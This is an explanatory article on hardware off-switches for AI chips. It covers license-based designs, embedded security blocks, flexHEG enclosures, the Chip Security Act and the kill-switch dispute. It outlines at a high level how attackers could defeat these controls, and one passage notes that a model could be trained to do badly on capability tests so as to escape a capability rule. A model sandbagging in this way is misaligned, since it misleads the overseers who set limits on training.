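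Petrie would put thousands of these blocks in each chip and give each a simple but essential task, such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control. The signature check takes about 9,000 logic gates, so a block needs roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in a chip like Nvidia's H100.

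With so many blocks, random faults would hardly ever prevent a stop. The danger is a design flaw shared by all the blocks, the common-cause problem again. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip that differ in their cryptography. One kind uses none and instead checks parts of a long secret that the authorizer also holds.

A fault in any one of the ten thousand blocks could also stop a healthy chip. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of such a fault in a year, about 1% of chips would stop needlessly each year. That seems tolerable for training, since Meta's Llama 3 run had interruptions at a rate of about 17 a year for every 100 chips.

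The allowance is measured in operations, not hours, so an owner who ran a chip at half speed could make a week's allowance last two weeks. It would still cap total computing, which is probably what matters most for a training run. The authorizer would have to refuse requests for extra licenses, or an owner could stockpile months of allowance.

Because the allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, refusing a new license and briefly cutting the power would stop the chip at once and keep it stopped. With the other methods, an operator can usually restart a run by restoring the power or resubmitting the job. The disadvantage is that every chip would need a new license after an ordinary power failure, however much allowance it had left.

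### How long a license should last

Suppose each license covers seven days at full speed and the owner renews it at the last moment. If the authorizer decides at a random time to refuse further licenses, the refusal will take effect after 3.5 days on average and seven at most.

Shorter licenses would stop the chip sooner, but they would make an outage of the licensing service more likely to interrupt lawful work. Owners can protect themselves by renewing early, so that a chip always has some allowance in reserve. If each license adds L days and the owner renews with r days left, the delay after a refusal is

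average = r + L/2, maximum = r + L

The table shows the effect of a 12-hour outage, assuming that chips run at full speed and that their renewals are spread evenly over time.

| License length | Reserve | Average delay after a refusal | Longest delay | Chips that a 12-hour outage would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | None | 45 days | 90 days | 0.6% |
| 7 days | None | 3.5 days | 7 days | 7% |
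| 1 day | None | 12 hours | 1 day | 50% |
| 1 hour | None | 30 minutes | 1 hour | All |
| 7 days | 1 day | 4.5 days | 8 days | None |
| 1 hour | 1 day | 24.5 hours | 25 hours | None |

Losing even 0.6% of chips would be a problem for training. On a cluster of 16,384 chips, that is about 91 chips, enough to halt a run that works in lockstep. A developer would therefore want a reserve, and the last row shows that, with the same reserve, frequent renewals give a much shorter delay than weekly licenses.

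Any reserve that keeps a chip running through an outage also delays a shutdown, because the chip cannot distinguish an outage from a refusal. No license arrives in either case, so a chip that can run through a day-long outage can also run for a day after a refusal. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. Better backup channels would let the authorizer make the reserve smaller.

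The effect on a run also depends on when its chips' licenses expire. If 16,384 chips had evenly spaced seven-day licenses, one would expire every 37 seconds after a refusal to renew, so a run whose chips work in lockstep would stop within a minute. The developer could then restart on the remaining chips as the cluster shrank, completing up to as much work as the full cluster would do in 3.5 days. If all the licenses expired together, the run would continue until they did. A run with three days left would have a 57% chance of finishing first.

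A delay of days is too long for an emergency like the one at OpenAI in September 2026, when staff needed to stop a run within minutes. Licensing works better for chips that officials can't reach any other way, and for keeping a run stopped once someone has halted it.

### Firmware and sealed enclosures

Petrie's earlier proposal, from 2024, put the license check in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. It relied on security hardware that chips already had, so it would have been the fastest kind of off-switch to introduce. But an attacker with physical access may need to defeat only one protection. Petrie designed the embedded blocks to remove that single point of failure.

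A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how this processor would inspect everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and could enforce rules about its use. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the processor's secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers deliberately provide no way to trigger this response remotely, so that hackers could not use it to destroy chips.

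| Design | What enforces the stop | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Security hardware already in the chip | Quickest to introduce | One successful attack may be enough |
| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of circuits spread through the chip | An attacker must defeat most of them | Works only in newly designed chips |
| FlexHEG | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure | Can enforce detailed rules | Hardest to build |

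The main appeal of flexHEGs is that they can enforce detailed rules. A guarantee processor could require a license only for computations above a certain size, or require several governments to approve each large training run. It could also block further training of a model that had passed a capability threshold. This kind of switch could stop a training run without interrupting customer services, which a breaker at a substation can't do.

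The capability rule is the most useful for safety and the hardest to enforce. A developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. A limit on total computation would avoid that problem.

Owners would have to install firmware updates regularly, perhaps every three months, or the guarantee processor would block the chip. That interval is short enough for changing the rules but too long for an emergency. Governments could shorten it, but they would need to do so before a crisis, because an owner who refused updates could presumably keep running the chip under the old rules until the current interval ended.

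### Doubts about security

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival countries could check that each had kept its promises about AI. It describes six largely separate layers of verification, based on the literature and 18 expert interviews. The layer built into chips might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but for now it "poses unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges".

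A country may not trust the companies that design and make the chips, because a supplier could leave a hidden way to bypass the protections or switch the chip off. To check for this, inspectors would need to scan a sample of finished chips and compare them with the published design, but methods for doing this reliably still need work.

Attackers have also broken the protections on many earlier chips. Hardware flaws can be much harder to fix than software flaws, and Baker and colleagues note that insecure AI chips might have to be replaced. They expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, determined states could get around both built-in protections and attached monitoring devices.

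Their subject is verification, but an off-switch needs the same protection against tampering. Protecting an off-switch is easier in one respect. Petrie aims mainly to stop a secret project with about a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and treats resisting a government as a more ambitious goal. If each chip took days of delicate laboratory work to unlock, someone might unlock a few hundred but not the tens of thousands that a leading training run needs. A flaw that an attacker could exploit through software would be much worse, because the same attack would work on every chip.

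Nobody has yet shown that off-switches built into AI chips work in practice. Petrie's paper gives estimates but reports no working prototype. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies they studied had yet to be built or stress-tested. Engineers therefore have no operating record from which to calculate a probability of failure on demand, as they do for reactor breakers or shutdown valves.

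Another problem for offline data centers is that the random numbers must leave the building, and stolen data can be disguised as random numbers. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks sending 16 bytes each would produce 160 kilobytes per chip, or 16 gigabytes per renewal for 100,000 chips.

Introducing the switches would also be slow. Petrie notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every new Nvidia chip had a switch from a certain date, older chips would provide only about 8% of the total three years later. Those older chips could still do a lot of training. The world's AI chips in late 2025, none of which would have a switch, had about 15 times the computing power of the Abilene campus.

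### Who signs the licenses

Whoever holds the signing keys controls every licensed chip. A thief who copied the keys could issue unlimited licenses and defeat the switch. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, all the chips would stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each license.

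Requiring several signatures on a shutdown order makes the order easier to block, but if chips need a signed license to run, the same requirement makes them easier to stop. If five governments must all sign each license, any one of them can stop every chip by refusing. Requiring three of the five signatures is a reasonable compromise, because stopping the chips then takes three refusals and forging a license takes three stolen keys.

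Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, since tools for verifying an agreement could also concentrate power. In a licensing system, negotiators would have to require that approval for refusing a license. If several parties instead had to approve each license before it was granted, one government could veto everybody's computing.

### What Congress would require

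The Chip Security Act, which Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, is mainly meant to stop smugglers from diverting American AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then sought to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

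Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote on the bill that week, but it was not yet law.

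*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the House defense bill in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose among several kinds, including on-site audits, written confirmation from a trusted company that it still has the chips, and location checks over a network.

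For a location check, a trusted server in a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer because the signal cannot travel faster.

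None of this would stop a chip from working. The June text states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) This does not forbid a kill switch, and the text leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. Officials might try to use those powers to require one, but opponents would argue that Congress had deliberately declined to do so.

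The June text also does not direct the department to apply its requirements to chips in the United States, so it would give officials no new way to stop a training run at a campus like Abilene. It could still help them stop training runs abroad by showing them where the chips are.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes two parts of the version that the House committee passed in March. That version called for "periodic" audits, which an owner might predict and prepare for. It also gave the department a year to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill, and stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years. Both criticisms are fair, and the June text kept the audit wording and the one-year deadline. Unannounced audits would be an easy improvement, similar to the random drills that pipeline operators already have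 to hold for hand-operated valves.

The defense bill would also require a government license for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. If the department could withdraw such a license, a cloud company would have to cut off the foreign customer, which it could do without new hardware by suspending the account.

### The argument over kill switches

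On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and claims that remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had tracking or remote shutdown functions.

Nvidia responded within days that its chips do not have kill switches and should not be required to have them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company used "kill switch" to mean a way to disable an exported chip remotely without the user's consent. It argued mainly that hackers and hostile governments would find and exploit any such function.

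The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar case against the original Senate bill. That bill would have required officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which the center regards as effectively a kill switch. It warns that people could die if chips in hospitals or critical infrastructure shut down without a backup. Calling a feasibility study a kill switch is an exaggeration, but the safety concern is valid, particularly for chips that run finished models.

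The hacking argument is strong against a chip that obeys an "off" command but weaker against the licensing designs. Under those designs, someone who stole the signing keys could keep chips running but not order them to stop. To stop them, an attacker would have to destroy all the keys, block the licensing service until the chips' allowances ran out, or find a flaw in the blocks.

Licensing does not reassure a foreign buyer who fears the license issuer more than hackers. If American officials alone signed the licenses, they could shut down another country's chips in a trade dispute by ignoring renewal requests. Buyers would have good reason to choose chips without the switch, even if those chips were slower. Shared control might persuade them to accept the switch, but it would require an agreement between governments that do not trust each other.

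Tracking is less threatening but also contentious. In July 2026 Beijing condemned the chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argue that location checks would let the United States approve more exports, because officials could catch smugglers without restricting everyone else.

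In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the proposed chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Democratic Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

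Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On November 30 the company announced that it would require smaller cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether the chips are in authorized places, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

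Location-reporting software can only report on chips whose operators run it, and a smuggler would not install it. Requiring a renewable license for the chips to operate would give the smuggler a reason to cooperate, because the authorizer could demand proof of location before each renewal.
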